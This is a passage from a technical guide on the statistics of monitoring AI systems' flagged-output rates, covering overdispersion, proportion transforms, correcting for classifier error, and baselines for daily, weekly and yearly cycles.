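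In January 2020, 5.9% of the companies exceeded their alert thresholds, and in February 7.9% did. In March, when France went into lockdown, the share rose to 56.8%. The researchers warn against reading the March peak as a measure of COVID-19 infections, because the government had also granted sick leave to employees who had to stay home with their children. The offset, which corrected for company size, could not correct for this change in what counted as sick leave.

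### How much a rate varies by chance

A conversation either contains a flagged output or does not. If a share p of conversations do, the variance of one such yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent outcomes divides the variance by n:

variance of a rate = p(1 − p) / n

The variation therefore depends on both the rate and the exposure. At a rate of 0.02%, the standard deviation is about 0.0014 percentage points with 1,000,000 conversations and 0.02 points, as large as the rate itself, with 5,000. At a rate of 2%, the standard deviation with 1,000,000 conversations is about 0.014 points, ten times as large. Suppose an operator raises an alarm whenever any rate climbs by 0.01 points. At a rate of 0.02%, segments with 5,000 conversations would set off frequent false alarms, and a problem in a segment with 1,000,000 would not set one off until the rise reached about seven standard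 deviations.

Suppose an operator expects 200 flagged conversations among 1,000,000 and finds 250. If conversations are flagged independently, the standard deviation is the square root of 200, about 14, so the excess of 50 is 3.5 standard deviations. Chance would produce a count that high on about one day in 2,800. If the variance is four times as large, the standard deviation doubles to 28 and the excess is only 1.8 standard deviations. Chance would then produce such a count on about one day in 25, or roughly once a month, even if nothing were wrong with the system.

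Modest clustering by user is enough to make the variance four times the Poisson value. If every affected user has four flagged conversations, 200 flagged conversations come from 50 users. The number of affected users varies by about 7, the square root of 50, so the number of flagged conversations varies by about 28.

The operator can estimate this factor from quiet days in the past:

dispersion factor = average of (observed − expected)² / expected

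An average near one is consistent with independent events. If the analyst estimated coefficients from the same days, the divisor should be the number of days minus the number of coefficients. Warton and Hui (2011) used a closely related ratio in *The arcsine is asinine* when they reanalyzed the proportion of fish with empty stomachs across many species. The variation that the model left unexplained was about 21 times what independent fish would have produced.

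There are two common ways to include overdispersion in a regression, and they disagree when traffic grows:

quasi-Poisson: variance = φ × expected count

negative binomial: variance = expected count + (expected count)² / θ

With φ = 4 and θ = 67, the quasi-Poisson and negative binomial models both give a variance of about 800 at an expected count of 200, so they treat the day with 250 flagged conversations alike. At an expected count of 2,000, the standard deviation is 89 under the quasi-Poisson model and 248 under the negative binomial. A day with 2,200 flagged conversations would then be 2.2 standard deviations above the expected count under the quasi-Poisson model and 0.8 under the negative binomial.

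The quasi-Poisson form fits flags that arrive in bundles, as in the example of users with four flags each. The negative binomial fits a true rate that drifts a little from day to day, because drift affects all conversations at once, so more traffic does not average it away. With θ = 67, the drift is about 12% of the rate. Duchemin and colleagues chose the negative binomial partly because the quasi-Poisson was hard to fit with random effects, so their choice is weak evidence about which form suits AI logs. An operator can check which form fits by plotting past days' squared deviations against their expected counts, using both small and large segments.

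### Putting proportions on one scale

Before computers made such regressions easy, analysts often transformed proportions so that the variance would be the same at every level. The method starts from an approximation. If g is a smooth function, the variance of g(p) is roughly the variance of p times the square of g's slope. To cancel the p(1 − p) in the formula above, the slope has to be proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). The arcsine of the square root of p has the slope 1/(2√(p(1 − p))), and so

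variance of arcsin(√p) ≈ [1 / (4p(1 − p))] × [p(1 − p) / n] = 1/(4n)

The variance of the transformed proportion no longer depends on the rate, but it still depends on the exposure, n. Warton and Hui point out that the transformation therefore equalizes the variance only between proportions with the same n. It also works badly when p is close to zero or one, and most AI failure rates are close to zero.

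More broadly, Warton and Hui argue that results on the arcsine scale are hard to interpret and can be absurd. In one of their examples, a model on that scale showed plants losing more leaf area during leaf expansion the longer the expansion took. When they converted its predictions back to the original scale, the loss was 0.42% both for leaves that took 5.35 days to expand and for leaves that took 19.

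They recommend logistic regression, which models the log of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and treats the data as binomial (x successes in n tries). In their simulations it detected real differences more often than the arcsine method, though at small sample sizes much of that advantage came from a higher rate of false positives. After they corrected for this, the version with random effects usually kept an advantage of 5–15%. Logistic regression with no allowance for overdispersion gave too many false positives on overdispersed data, no matter how much data they simulated. Each simulated proportion was out of 12, far fewer than the number of conversations in most AI segments, so the gain in power may not carry over, but the warning about overdispersion almost certainly does.

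#### The dispute over the double arcsine

In 1950 Freeman and Tukey proposed a variant that averages two arcsines, one for the observed count a and one for a + 1:

½ [arcsin√(a/(n + 1)) + arcsin√((a + 1)/(n + 1))], with variance about 1/(4n + 2)

The double arcsine transform keeps the variance steadier than the plain arcsine does when counts are near zero. But the 1s added in its formula have more effect when the exposure n is small, so the same proportion gets a different value at each exposure. Röver and Friede (2022), in *Double arcsine transform not appropriate for meta-analysis*, show that this can reverse the order of two proportions. A study with 32 cases among 16,557 people has a higher proportion (0.193%) than one with 1 case among 676 (0.148%), but its transformed value is lower (0.0443 against 0.0464).

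The same happens with AI segments of unequal size. One flagged conversation in 5,000 and 200 in 1,000,000 are both rates of 0.02%. The plain arcsine gives 0.0141 for both, but the double arcsine gives 0.0171 for the small segment and 0.0142 for the large one. In the large segment, a value of 0.0171 would correspond to about 290 flagged conversations, not 200.

Converting an average back into a proportion is a problem when sample sizes differ, because the analyst has to choose a single one. Schwarzer, Chemaitelly and colleagues (2019), in *Seriously misleading results using inverse of Freeman‐Tukey double arcsine transformation in meta‐analysis*, combined five studies of hepatitis C in Nepal, with between 29 and more than 200,000 participants. Three other methods gave a prevalence of about 1.95 per 1,000 under the simpler of two statistical models. The double arcsine, using the customary harmonic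 mean of the sample sizes (85), gave 0.00, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.00, although the studies had found infections.

Abdulmajeed, Chivese and Doi (2025), in *Overcoming challenges in prevalence meta-analysis*, defend the double arcsine method and argue that the mistake was using the harmonic mean. They replace it with the inverse of the combined estimate's variance and get 1.908 per 1,000 for the same five studies. In their simulated meta-analyses of very small proportions, the double arcsine's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the logit. They accept that the transformed value shifts with sample size, but found a shift only in the third decimal place.

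Their repair handles Schwarzer's example well but is less useful to an AI operator. Sample sizes in the simulations ranged only from 2,500 to 12,500, while the sizes of AI segments can differ by a factor of thousands. A shift in the third decimal is small in general, but in the example above it is a fifth of the transformed value. The simulations also compared the double arcsine only with a transformed logit. They left out the plain arcsine, which Röver and Friede call the obvious alternative, and the models that use the counts directly, which Schwarzer and colleagues recommend.

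#### The logit and zero counts

The logit, log(p/(1 − p)), is easier to interpret. For rare failures it is almost the log of the rate, so a difference of 0.69 between two days means that the rate doubled. Lin and Xu (2020), in *Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions*, give its variance as 1/a + 1/(n − a), where a is the number of events among n outputs. On a day without any flagged outputs, both the logit and its variance are undefined, because they require the log of zero and division by zero. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the count, so a day with zero flagged conversations in 5,000 is analyzed as if its rate were 0.01%. Adding 0.1 instead would give 0.002%, and Lin and Xu warn that for rare events the correction can considerably affect the combined result.

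Modeling the counts as binomial avoids the problem because a binomial count can be zero. Lin and Xu note that such models can fail to converge with fewer than about ten events or studies, in which case the combined estimate from any method should be treated with caution.

### Small counts

In a small segment, approximations that work for the whole service can be badly wrong. Suppose a segment has 5,000 conversations, one expected flagged conversation and four observed. The standard deviation is 1, so the excess is 3 standard deviations, which on a normal curve has a probability of 0.13%. But a count with a mean of one does not follow a normal curve. The operator can calculate the probability of four or more directly, by subtracting the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 from one:

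1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) = 0.019

The true chance is 1.9%, fourteen times the first answer. This figure comes from the Poisson distribution, which is almost identical to the binomial for such rare events. The table applies each method to both examples, assuming that conversations are independent and the baseline rate is known.

| Method | 250 observed, 200 expected (1,000,000 conversations) | 4 observed, 1 expected (5,000 conversations) |
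|---|---|---|
| Untransformed | 3.5 SD, 0.02% | 3.0 SD, 0.13% |
| Arcsine | 3.3 SD, 0.04% | 2.0 SD, 2.3% |
| Double arcsine | 3.3 SD, 0.04% | 1.8 SD, 3.4% |
| Logit | 3.5 SD, 0.02% | 2.8 SD, 0.3% |
| Exact tail probability | 0.04% | 1.9% |

With a million conversations, every method leads to the same decision. With 5,000, the plain arcsine comes closest to the exact probability. That fits Lin and Xu's view that the arcsine family's faults in combining studies do not rule it out for a single study. But a computer can calculate the exact probability instantly, so there is little reason to approximate it. An operator who watches 100 segments of 5,000 conversations each should expect two of them to show four or more flagged conversations on an ordinary day.

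The exact probability is correct only if the conversations are independent. If every affected user produces four flagged conversations, an expected count of one flagged conversation corresponds to 0.25 expected affected users. The chance of at least one affected user, and so of four or more flagged conversations, is then 22%. The quickest check on a small cluster is therefore to count the users who produced it.

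Drift in the true rate matters much less here. The beta-binomial model describes it by drawing each day's rate from a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between zero and one, and then drawing the count from a binomial with that rate. Its variance is

n p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between two conversations on the same day. With 1,000,000 conversations, a correlation of only 0.000003 is enough to make the variance four times as large. With 5,000 conversations, the same correlation raises it by 1.5%. An operator can thus use the exact calculation for a small segment and a beta-binomial or negative binomial for a large one, as long as the flags do not come in bundles.

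### Shares that sum to one

Operators often sort flagged outputs into types and chart each type's share. Suppose one day's 1,000 flagged outputs consist of 500 factual errors, 300 wrongful refusals and 200 garbled replies. The next day a fault doubles the garbled replies to 400, and nothing else changes. The share of factual errors falls from 50% to 42%, and that of refusals from 30% to 25%. Someone reading the chart could wrongly conclude that the model had become more accurate and more willing to help.

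Shares have to sum to one, so one share can fall only because another rises. A log-ratio removes this link by comparing two types directly:

log(garbled replies / wrongful refusals)

The log-ratio of garbled replies to refusals rises from log(200/300) to log(400/300), an increase of log 2, or 0.69. The log-ratio of factual errors to refusals stays at log(500/300). Total traffic cancels out, since doubling it would double both counts. If events are independent, the variance of a log-ratio is about the sum of one over each count, so the log-ratio of log(400/300) for garbled replies has a standard deviation of √(1/400 + 1/300), or about 0.08.

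The ratio of garbled replies to refusals doubles whether garbled replies double or refusals halve, so the analyst needs a reference type that rarely changes. The analyst can instead compare each type with the geometric mean of all the types, but a jump in one type then also moves the reference slightly. Zero counts cause the same problem as in the logit.

An operator who knows the exposure can chart each type's rate per conversation instead of its share. Log-ratios are most useful when exposure is missing or distorted. In user feedback, for example, fewer complaints about simple errors can make other problems look more common. Log-ratios assume that each output has exactly one type, but OpenAI notes that its mental-health categories overlap, since one message can show signs of both self-harm and emotional reliance.

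### Correcting for classifier error

Every calculation so far has taken the flags as given. If a classifier has sensitivity Se (the share of real failures that it flags) and specificity Sp (the share of good outputs that it leaves alone), the rate it reports is

reported rate = Se × true rate + (1 − Sp) × (1 − true rate)

As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

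true rate = (reported rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The correction is often small for a common problem. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) uses a classifier to estimate how many add-on packages for AI agents have security vulnerabilities. The classifier flagged 26.1% of the packages. In a hand-checked set of 200, it correctly flagged 52 of 63 vulnerable packages (82.5%) and correctly passed 129 of 137 safe ones (94.2%). The corrected rate is 26.5%, because the misses and false flags nearly cancel out.

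If the same classifier reports a rate of 1%, the formula gives an impossible rate of about −6%, because false flags alone should have produced a reported rate of 5.8%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the estimate to zero whenever the reported rate is lower than the false-flag rate, which was 3.2% for that study's language model judge.

For a rare failure, the specificity has to be known with extreme precision. Take the earlier example of a classifier that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 0.12% of good conversations. When 0.10% of conversations fail, it reports 0.20%, and the formula recovers 0.10%. Now suppose that the operator estimated the 0.12% by reviewing 2,000 good conversations. Only two or three would have been false flags, so the estimate is very rough. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval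 that adds up the uncertainty in the reported rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. In simplified form, the standard error is

√[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)

where r is the reported rate, π the corrected one, n the number of outputs that the classifier scored, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of good and bad outputs in the hand-checked set. The middle term is about 300 times the first, and the standard error comes to 0.097 percentage points, nearly as large as the true rate of 0.10%. Reducing it to 0.0125 points would take about 150,000 hand-checked good conversations, even if the operator knew the sensitivity exactly.

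*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a language model to find cases of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, reaches the same conclusion for a prevalence near one in a thousand. Unless specificity is almost perfect, false positives outnumber true cases and the corrected count becomes meaningless. The study applies the correction only within a set of "hits", where the reported prevalence is about a thousand times higher. An AI operator could similarly run a first screen that takes little compute and correct only within the outputs it selects, but this would not count failures that the screen misses.

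A classifier with 99.99% specificity would flag 0.01% of messages even if no user had shown signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, but its announcement does not give the classifier's error rates.

Low sensitivity is a separate problem, because missed defects make the reported rate too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies language models that check the work of AI agents handling transactions. It uses a sensitivity of about 0.2 for the checker, at which a reported defect rate of 10% would imply a true rate of 29–56%. The paper presents this range only as an illustration, because it measured sensitivity per pattern of defect, while the reported rate was per turn of the conversation. Sensitivity has to use the same unit as the rate, so an operator who changes the rate's denominator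 needs to measure sensitivity again. In one case the checker flagged nothing, and no formula can recover a true rate from a reported rate of zero.

A single model can correct for both classifier error and overdispersion. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tests a ranking of security risks against a large collection of incidents, using a negative binomial model that also adjusts for the classifier's errors. Where fewer than half of a category's labels are correct, the correction is larger than the count being corrected. For one group of incidents, nobody had measured the share of labels that were correct, so the model gave every value from zero to one equal probability.

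Day-to-day comparison is easier than estimating the true rate. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, then

change in reported rate = (Se + Sp − 1) × change in true rate

With the classifier above, the multiplier is 0.80, so a rise in the reported rate means a rise in failures, and the operator can set an alarm on the reported rate without correcting it. This may no longer hold if a new model changes the classifier's error rates. Suppose an update cuts the true failure rate from 0.10% to 0.08%, but the new model's longer replies raise the false-flag rate from 0.12% to 0.15%. The reported rate rises from 0.20% to 0.21%, even though the new model fails less often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that applying one set of error rates to two models can give a difference with the wrong sign, even after the Rogan–Gladen correction.

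The operator should measure the error rates again for each new model, using hand-labeled outputs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing those outputs by the same random procedure as the sample behind the reported rate, because a set chosen for convenience may contain easier cases than real traffic.

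## How is a baseline fitted to daily, weekly and yearly cycles?

Regression with an offset predicts the number of flagged outputs expected from a given amount of use, but its simplest form assumes the same rate at every hour and in every season. AI use varies by time of day, day of the week and season, so a baseline that ignores these cycles can raise alarms at the same time every week.

### When people use AI, and for what

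With *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) released a year-long log of 6.12 billion requests to a platform that hosts thousands of models. Traffic was highest in the afternoon and evening (Universal Time), especially on weekdays, and lower overnight and on weekends. This pattern persisted while the daily total rose to a peak in late summer and fall 2025 and then declined.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted models, found the fewest requests around 6–8 a.m. and the most around 3–4 p.m. The number of active users rose again between 9 and 11 p.m. without a matching rise in requests, so requests per user fell. Even if every request were equally likely to fail, failures per user would dip late in the evening.

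Some services have almost no daily cycle. *FineServe* (2026) reports no pronounced one on a platform with customers around the world. Usage in each country may still follow a strong daily cycle even when the total is flat, so an operator who monitors countries separately should check each one for a cycle.

School calendars add a yearly cycle to usage. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) found that students' questions increased toward midterm and final exams and fell during the fall break. Use was heaviest from 6 p.m. to 1 a.m. By contrast, *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) found that use of the study assistant Syntea was concentrated around midday, so even two products for students can need different baselines.

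The evidence for a summer drop in general chatbot use is weaker. Futurism reported that use of OpenAI's models fell from an average of 79.6 billion tokens a day in May 2025 to 36.7 billion in June, when schools typically let out. But the figures came from OpenRouter, which developers use to reach many companies' models, so they exclude students who use ChatGPT directly. OpenAI's own public figures, *Signals individual data* (2026), do not break ChatGPT use down by hour or weekday.

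The mix of tasks also varies by time of day, week and year. Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, classified about 144,000 Microsoft Copilot conversations a day from January to September 2025. Programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common on weekends. Religion and philosophy ranked higher among topics at night, and some school-related subjects ranked lower in summer. The researchers sampled about the same number of conversations every day, so their data describe the mix of tasks but not the volume.

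Around 35% of Claude conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026). Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average.

### Separate cycles for volume and failure rate

A weekly change in tasks can give the failure rate a weekly cycle even if the model never changes. Assume that a classifier flags 0.3% of personal conversations and 0.1% of all others. With Claude's approximate shares, the overall rate is

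weekday: 0.35 × 0.3% + 0.65 × 0.1% = 0.17%

weekend: 0.50 × 0.3% + 0.50 × 0.1% = 0.20%

If the service handles 1,000,000 conversations on a weekday and 500,000 on a Saturday, it will have about 1,700 flagged conversations on the weekday and 1,000 on the Saturday. An operator who corrects only for volume would expect 850 on Saturday. The excess of 150 is about five standard deviations if conversations are independent, so the operator would get a false alarm every weekend.

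An operator needs one baseline for the rate of anomalous outputs and another for exposure, the amount of use. The second baseline shows whether use is unusual, for example because users are leaving.

The model's performance may also have a cycle. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent one physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025. The average score was 0.632 out of 1 and did not drift over the three months. Cycles accounted for about 20% of the variation in the series and moved the score by up to 0.139 from peak to trough. They suggest that providers may use shortcuts that lower quality when servers are busy, but they did not observe server load.

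This evidence is tentative because it comes from one model and one problem. Each average of ten answers would vary by about 0.08 by chance, which is large compared with the cycle. The timing also only partly fits the proposed explanation. A daily cycle that changes over the week should produce peaks at periods of about 21 and 28 hours, but the observed peaks were at 21.0 and 30.9 hours.

A seasonal baseline could hide a regular cycle in answer quality. If it were fitted to months in which answers got worse every weekday afternoon, it would treat bad afternoons as normal. Operators can check for such a cycle by sending a fixed set of prompts around the clock, as Tschisgale and Wulff did. Because the prompts never change, a cycle in the scores cannot come from changes in what users ask.

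### The EARS rules

The simplest baselines use only the last few days. The best-known rules of this kind come from CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), which monitors daily counts in places that may have little history. It has three rules, called C1, C2 and C3. In the formulas, t is today:

C1 = (today's count − mean of days t−7 to t−1) / standard deviation of those days

C2 = (today's count − mean of days t−9 to t−3) / standard deviation of those days

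C3 = sum of max(0, C2 − 1) over today and the two previous days

C1 and C2 raise an alarm above 3, and C3 raises one above 2. C2 leaves a gap of two days between the baseline and the current day so that a problem that began yesterday does not raise today's baseline. C3 detects moderate excesses that last, by adding the amounts by which C2 exceeds 1 over three days. If C2 is 1.8, 1.9 and 1.7 on successive days, it never comes close to its own threshold, but C3 reaches 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.7 = 2.4 and raises an alarm.

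A later version compares each weekday with the seven most recent weekdays and each weekend day with the seven most recent weekend days, again with a two-day gap. Separate baselines helped in the clinics that Tokars and colleagues tested, which had a strong weekly cycle, but not in the emergency departments. Seven weekend days reach back more than three weeks, so the weekend baseline is slow to follow a real change in use.

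### A false alarm on Monday

An invented example shows why the choice of days matters. A small operator counts complaints but keeps no daily record of conversations. Complaints peak on Mondays and fall by almost half on weekends. Nothing goes wrong until the second Saturday, when a fault raises complaints to 160.

The table compares two baselines for the second week. One is the mean of the previous seven days. The other is the mean of the previous five weekdays or, on a weekend, the previous two weekend days. Both rules take the standard deviation (SD) to be the square root of the expected count, as for independent complaints, and raise an alarm at 3 SD.

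| Day | Week 1 | Week 2 | Seven-day mean | Difference | Mean of similar days | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 224 | 228 | 176 | +3.9 SD, alarm | 203 | +1.8 SD |
| Tuesday | 202 | 199 | 177 | +1.7 SD | 204 | −0.3 SD |
| Wednesday | 198 | 203 | 176 | +2.0 SD | 203 | 0.0 SD |
| Thursday | 200 | 196 | 177 | +1.4 SD | 204 | −0.6 SD |
| Friday | 190 | 194 | 176 | +1.3 SD | 203 | −0.6 SD |
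| Saturday | 108 | 160 | 177 | −1.3 SD | 109 | +4.9 SD, alarm |
| Sunday | 110 | 107 | 184 | −5.7 SD | 135 | −2.4 SD |

The seven-day baseline raises a false alarm on an ordinary Monday because two quiet weekend days lower the mean. It misses the real fault on Saturday because 160 complaints is low compared with a mean taken mostly from weekdays. The weekday baseline correctly flags Saturday but not Monday. However, Sunday's baseline of 135 includes Saturday's fault, so a second fault on Sunday would have been harder to detect.

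With the same data, C1 would be insensitive instead of raising false alarms. It calculates the standard deviation from the seven days themselves, and the gap between weekdays and weekends raises that to 47. Its threshold on Monday would be 176 + 3 × 47, or about 317 complaints, so a real fault would have to increase Monday's complaints by almost 40% to trigger it. The weekly cycle alone can never trigger C1, because its window always contains the same day of the previous week, and no value in a set of seven can lie more than 2.27 standard deviations above the mean of the set.

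Monday is still 1.8 standard deviations above the weekday baseline because Mondays are busier than other weekdays. US military clinics see a similar surge in patients after a closure. According to Marsden-Haug and colleagues, the clinics' surveillance system treats weekends and holidays differently from the days that follow them, so that these surges do not cause frequent false alarms.

### Regression with sine and cosine terms

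A regression can learn the cycles from a longer history. Zareie, Poorolajal and colleagues (2023), in *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model*, trace this approach to Serfling, who in 1963 modeled weekly deaths from pneumonia and influenza in 108 US cities. With one yearly wave, his equation is

expected deaths in week t = μ + αt + β sin(2πt/52) + γ cos(2πt/52)

Here μ is the average level and α is the long-term trend. The sine and cosine terms both repeat every 52 weeks and add up to one smooth wave. The wave rises and falls by √(β² + γ²), and the values of β and γ also set the week of its peak. If β is 30 and γ is 40, the wave adds 50 deaths at its highest point and subtracts 50 at its lowest. A second sine and cosine pair that repeats every 26 weeks allows a sharper winter peak or a flatter summer.

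The baseline should describe weeks without an epidemic, so analysts must remove past epidemics before fitting the equation. In the version that Costagliola introduced for influenza in 1991, they might remove the highest 15% of values. Zareie and colleagues consider this step one of the method's main weaknesses because there is no obvious way to decide how much to remove. They also note that Serfling assumed normally distributed errors with constant variance, which poorly suits overdispersed counts.

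For AI outputs, the same terms can go into the log-linear regression with an offset:

log(expected count) = log(exposure) + b₀ + weekday term + β sin(2πt/365) + γ cos(2πt/365)

where t now counts days. The waves now multiply the rate instead of adding to the count. If √(β² + γ²) is 0.1, the rate is about 10% above its average at the peak and 10% below at the lowest point.

Each day of the week gets its own term because the change from Friday to Saturday is abrupt and a smooth wave would blur it. An hourly model could give each of the 168 hours of the week its own term, though many would be estimated from few flagged outputs. Sine and cosine terms for the hours need less data, but the model should fit them separately for weekdays and weekends, since the hours of heavy use may differ.

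The alarm threshold then changes with the calendar. Lazarus and colleagues calculated how many new cases of lower respiratory illness in a typical neighborhood would be expected only once a year. The number was six on a Monday in January but four on a Sunday. Their daily figures also varied substantially more within the week than across the seasons. If AI traffic behaves similarly, an operator with little data should model the weekly cycle first, because it causes more variation and takes only a few weeks to learn.

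### The Farrington algorithms

Serfling's method suits one well-known disease with a regular season. Farrington and colleagues wanted a method that could monitor many diseases automatically, from those with a few reports a week to those with several hundred. Their algorithm, published in 1996, works on weekly counts in four steps:

1. It collects comparable weeks from the past. To assess week 20 of this year, it usually takes weeks 17 to 23 of each of the last five years, which gives 35 counts.
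2. It fits a quasi-Poisson regression, log(expected count) = α + βt, to those weeks. The seasons need no terms because all the weeks come from the same part of the year. If the trend is not statistically significant, the algorithm drops it.
3. It gives less weight to weeks that lie far above the fitted line, which are probably past outbreaks, and fits the regression again.
4. It calculates an upper limit for the current week and raises an alarm if the count exceeds it.

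The third step replaces the manual removal of epidemics. If 35 comparable weeks had about 200 cases each, except for one with 500, that outbreak would raise the upper 1% limit from about 233 to about 330, and the algorithm would miss moderate outbreaks. In the original version, a week more than one standard deviation above the fitted line gets a weight inversely proportional to the square of its distance from the line, so a week five standard deviations above it counts about a twenty-fifth as much as an ordinary week. Zareie and colleagues point out that this reduces the influence of past outbreaks but does not remove it.

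The fourth step corrects for the lopsided distribution of small counts. A Poisson count raised to the power 2/3 has a nearly symmetric distribution, so the algorithm calculates the limit on that scale and converts it back:

upper limit = μ × [1 + (2/3) × z × √(τ/μ)]^(3/2)

Here μ is the expected count and z is the normal-curve value for the chosen false-alarm rate, such as 2.33 for 1%. The term τ is the dispersion factor φ plus an allowance for uncertainty in μ. (Zareie and colleagues print the last exponent as 2/3, but reversing the transformation requires 3/2.)

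The correction matters most for small segments, such as the earlier one with one expected flagged conversation and four observed. With independent conversations and a known baseline, the normal curve gives a limit of 1 + 2.33 = 3.3, so four flagged conversations would raise an alarm. They would not exceed the Farrington limit of 4.1, which is the right result at the 1% level because the exact probability of four or more is 1.9%. With 200 expected and a dispersion factor of 4, the normal limit is 266 and the Farrington limit is 269, so the choice hardly matters.

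The original algorithm uses only 35 of the roughly 260 weeks in five years. Noufaily and colleagues published a "flexible" version in 2013 that uses nearly all of them, so it has to model the seasons. It divides each year into ten periods, one of seven weeks centered on the current week and nine of five weeks, and gives each period its own level. It keeps the trend even when the trend isn't significant, unless the data are very sparse. It also reduces the weight only of weeks more than 2.58 standard deviations above the fitted line. The original rule also reduced the weight of high weeks that were ordinary variation, which made the limit too low and caused false alarms.

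An AI operator could add log(exposure) to either version, as Duchemin and colleagues did for sick leave in their model based on the flexible algorithm.

### Seasonal-trend decomposition

Another approach splits the series into three parts:

count = trend + seasonal part + remainder

The most common form, known as STL, estimates the parts in turn. For daily data with a weekly cycle, it first subtracts a rough trend. It then smooths the Monday values from week to week, does the same for each of the other days, and uses the results as the seasonal part. Next it subtracts the seasonal part from the original counts and smooths what is left to get a better trend. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle. A robust version gives little weight to days with very large remainders, so one unusual day does not distort the estimates. The operator sets an alarm for large remainders, for example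 those above three times their usual spread.

Taking logs before decomposing a series makes its components multiply instead of add, which suits traffic whose weekend dip deepens as the service grows. Decomposing the log of the rate instead of the count removes the effect of exposure, but days with no flagged outputs need a correction, as with the logit.

STL makes few assumptions about the shape of a cycle and lets that shape change slowly. It is useful for looking at a series before choosing a regression. It has two weaknesses as an alarm. The trend at the end of the series, which matters most for detection, is estimated only from past days and changes as new days arrive. STL also treats a remainder of 10 the same way whether the expected count is 20 or 2,000, so it is a poor choice for small segments.

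### When the model is younger than the cycle

The Farrington algorithms need several years of comparable data, but ChatGPT has existed for less than four years, and a particular model version may be in use for only months. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, the number of models in use each day grew from fewer than 100 to more than 400, then settled at a lower level. Over the same year, requests became longer and replies shorter, so even one year of data comes from a workload that has since changed.

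A regression fitted to less than a full year of data cannot separate a seasonal effect from a trend. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026. It attributes part of the drop to winter break in some countries and mentions an influx of casual users at about the same time. One winter of data is not enough to separate the effect of the break, which is seasonal, from the effect of the new users, who may stay.

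The simplest option is to leave out the yearly cycle and fit the baseline to a few recent weeks. This assumes that seasonal changes are slow enough for the baseline to follow. The assumption fails at the start of a school term or in an exam period, when use can change within a week. An operator can note those dates in advance, as it would with holidays.

A second option is to pool data across versions:

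log(expected count) = log(exposure) + level of this version + weekday term + seasonal terms

Each version has its own level, but all share the same cycles. The model assumes that a season multiplies every version's failure rate by the same factor, which may be wrong if a new version attracts different users. Since new users drove most of the trend that Hicke and Tomlinson found on Copilot, last year's seasonal pattern may reflect last year's users. All the flags have to come from the same classifier, which may mean running the current one on stored outputs. If a company released a new version every September, the regression could not separate the effect of the new version from that of the new school year. Periods when two versions serve users at the same time help to separate the two effects.

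Hierarchical models relax the assumption that the cycles are identical. They let each version have its own weekday or seasonal pattern but pull it toward the average pattern, strongly when the version is new and weakly once it has its own history:

estimate = w × the version's own average + (1 − w) × the average of all versions

w = v / (v + s²/n)

where v is the variance between versions, s² is the variance of one observation and n is the number of observations. If a new version's rate on its first two Mondays is 20% above its weekly average, while earlier versions averaged 8% above, the model has to decide how much of the difference is chance. With a standard deviation of 5 points between versions and 10 points for a single Monday, w is 1/3 and the estimate is 12%. After twelve Mondays with the same average, w is 3/4 and the estimate is 17%.

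The method assumes that the new version differs from earlier ones about as much as they differ from one another. That assumption would fail if the company started using the new version for long automated coding tasks, and the method would then pull the version's estimated pattern toward an irrelevant average. Duchemin and colleagues' simpler model of sick leave gives every company the same seasonal pattern. An operator who applied it across languages or countries would be assuming that they all have the same holidays and school terms.

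The last option is to borrow the seasonal pattern of total traffic, which often has a longer history than any one model's flagged outputs. If total traffic fell by 30% between mid-November and late December in each of the past two years, an operator could expect 1,000 weekly complaints in mid-November to fall to about 700 by late December. This is useful for data without a good denominator, such as complaints. Where the operator knows the exposure, the offset already accounts for seasonal changes in volume, so borrowing the pattern would correct for them twice. Total traffic also can't show how the rate itself varies with the season.

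Borrowing assumes that each segment has the same seasonal pattern as the total, which may be wrong when a few large customers dominate. *CESNET-TimeSeries26* (2026) compared network traffic at 280 institutions during the summer recess and during teaching. Six institutions carried half of all traffic, and each of them carried 10% to 59% less in the recess. The median institution carried only 9% less, and at least a quarter carried more. Teaching faculties and dormitories emptied, while research clusters and hosting services kept running. The study concludes that a single seasonal curve averages two populations and describes neither. AI traffic may divide in a similar way between students and automated programs, so an operator should borrow the shape from a segment of the same kind, not from the total.

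### Slow failures and moving baselines

A moving baseline adapts to failures as well as to legitimate changes in use. If a fault raises flagged outputs from 200 to 300 a day and nobody fixes it, C2 compares the first three days with a baseline from before the fault. From the fourth day, the baseline window includes days with the fault, and from the tenth, every day in the window has it. The expected count is then 300, so the alarm stops even though the fault remains.

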